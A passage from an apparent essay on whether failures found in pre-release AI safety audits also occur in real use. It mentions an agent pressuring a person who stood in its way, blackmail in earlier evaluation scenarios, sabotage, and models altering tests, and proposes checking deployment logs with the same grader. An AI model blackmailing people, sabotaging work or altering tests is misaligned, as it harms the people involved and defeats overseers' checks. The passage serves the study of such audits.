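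The real attack loosely resembles the blackmail in Anthropic's earlier scenarios, since in both an agent put pressure on a person who stood in its way. The resemblance would be stronger evidence if somebody had predicted which model would do this and in what circumstances.

The lack of documented cases in real use is only weak evidence that the failures audits find would not occur there. Developers try to train away the failures they discover, so a successful audit can prevent the incident that would have confirmed its finding. Anthropic, for example, reports substantial progress against blackmail in its original scenarios. Some of the situations are also so rare that years of use might not produce one, and a company that suffered such an incident might keep it private.

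A developer could test more directly whether audit findings transfer by recording the failures found in audits before a release and then using the same grader to look for them in real conversations, as OpenAI did with its forecasts. This would work best for fairly common failures such as altering tests. For sabotage or blackmail, finding nothing in the logs would not rule out that the model would misbehave if the situation arose.
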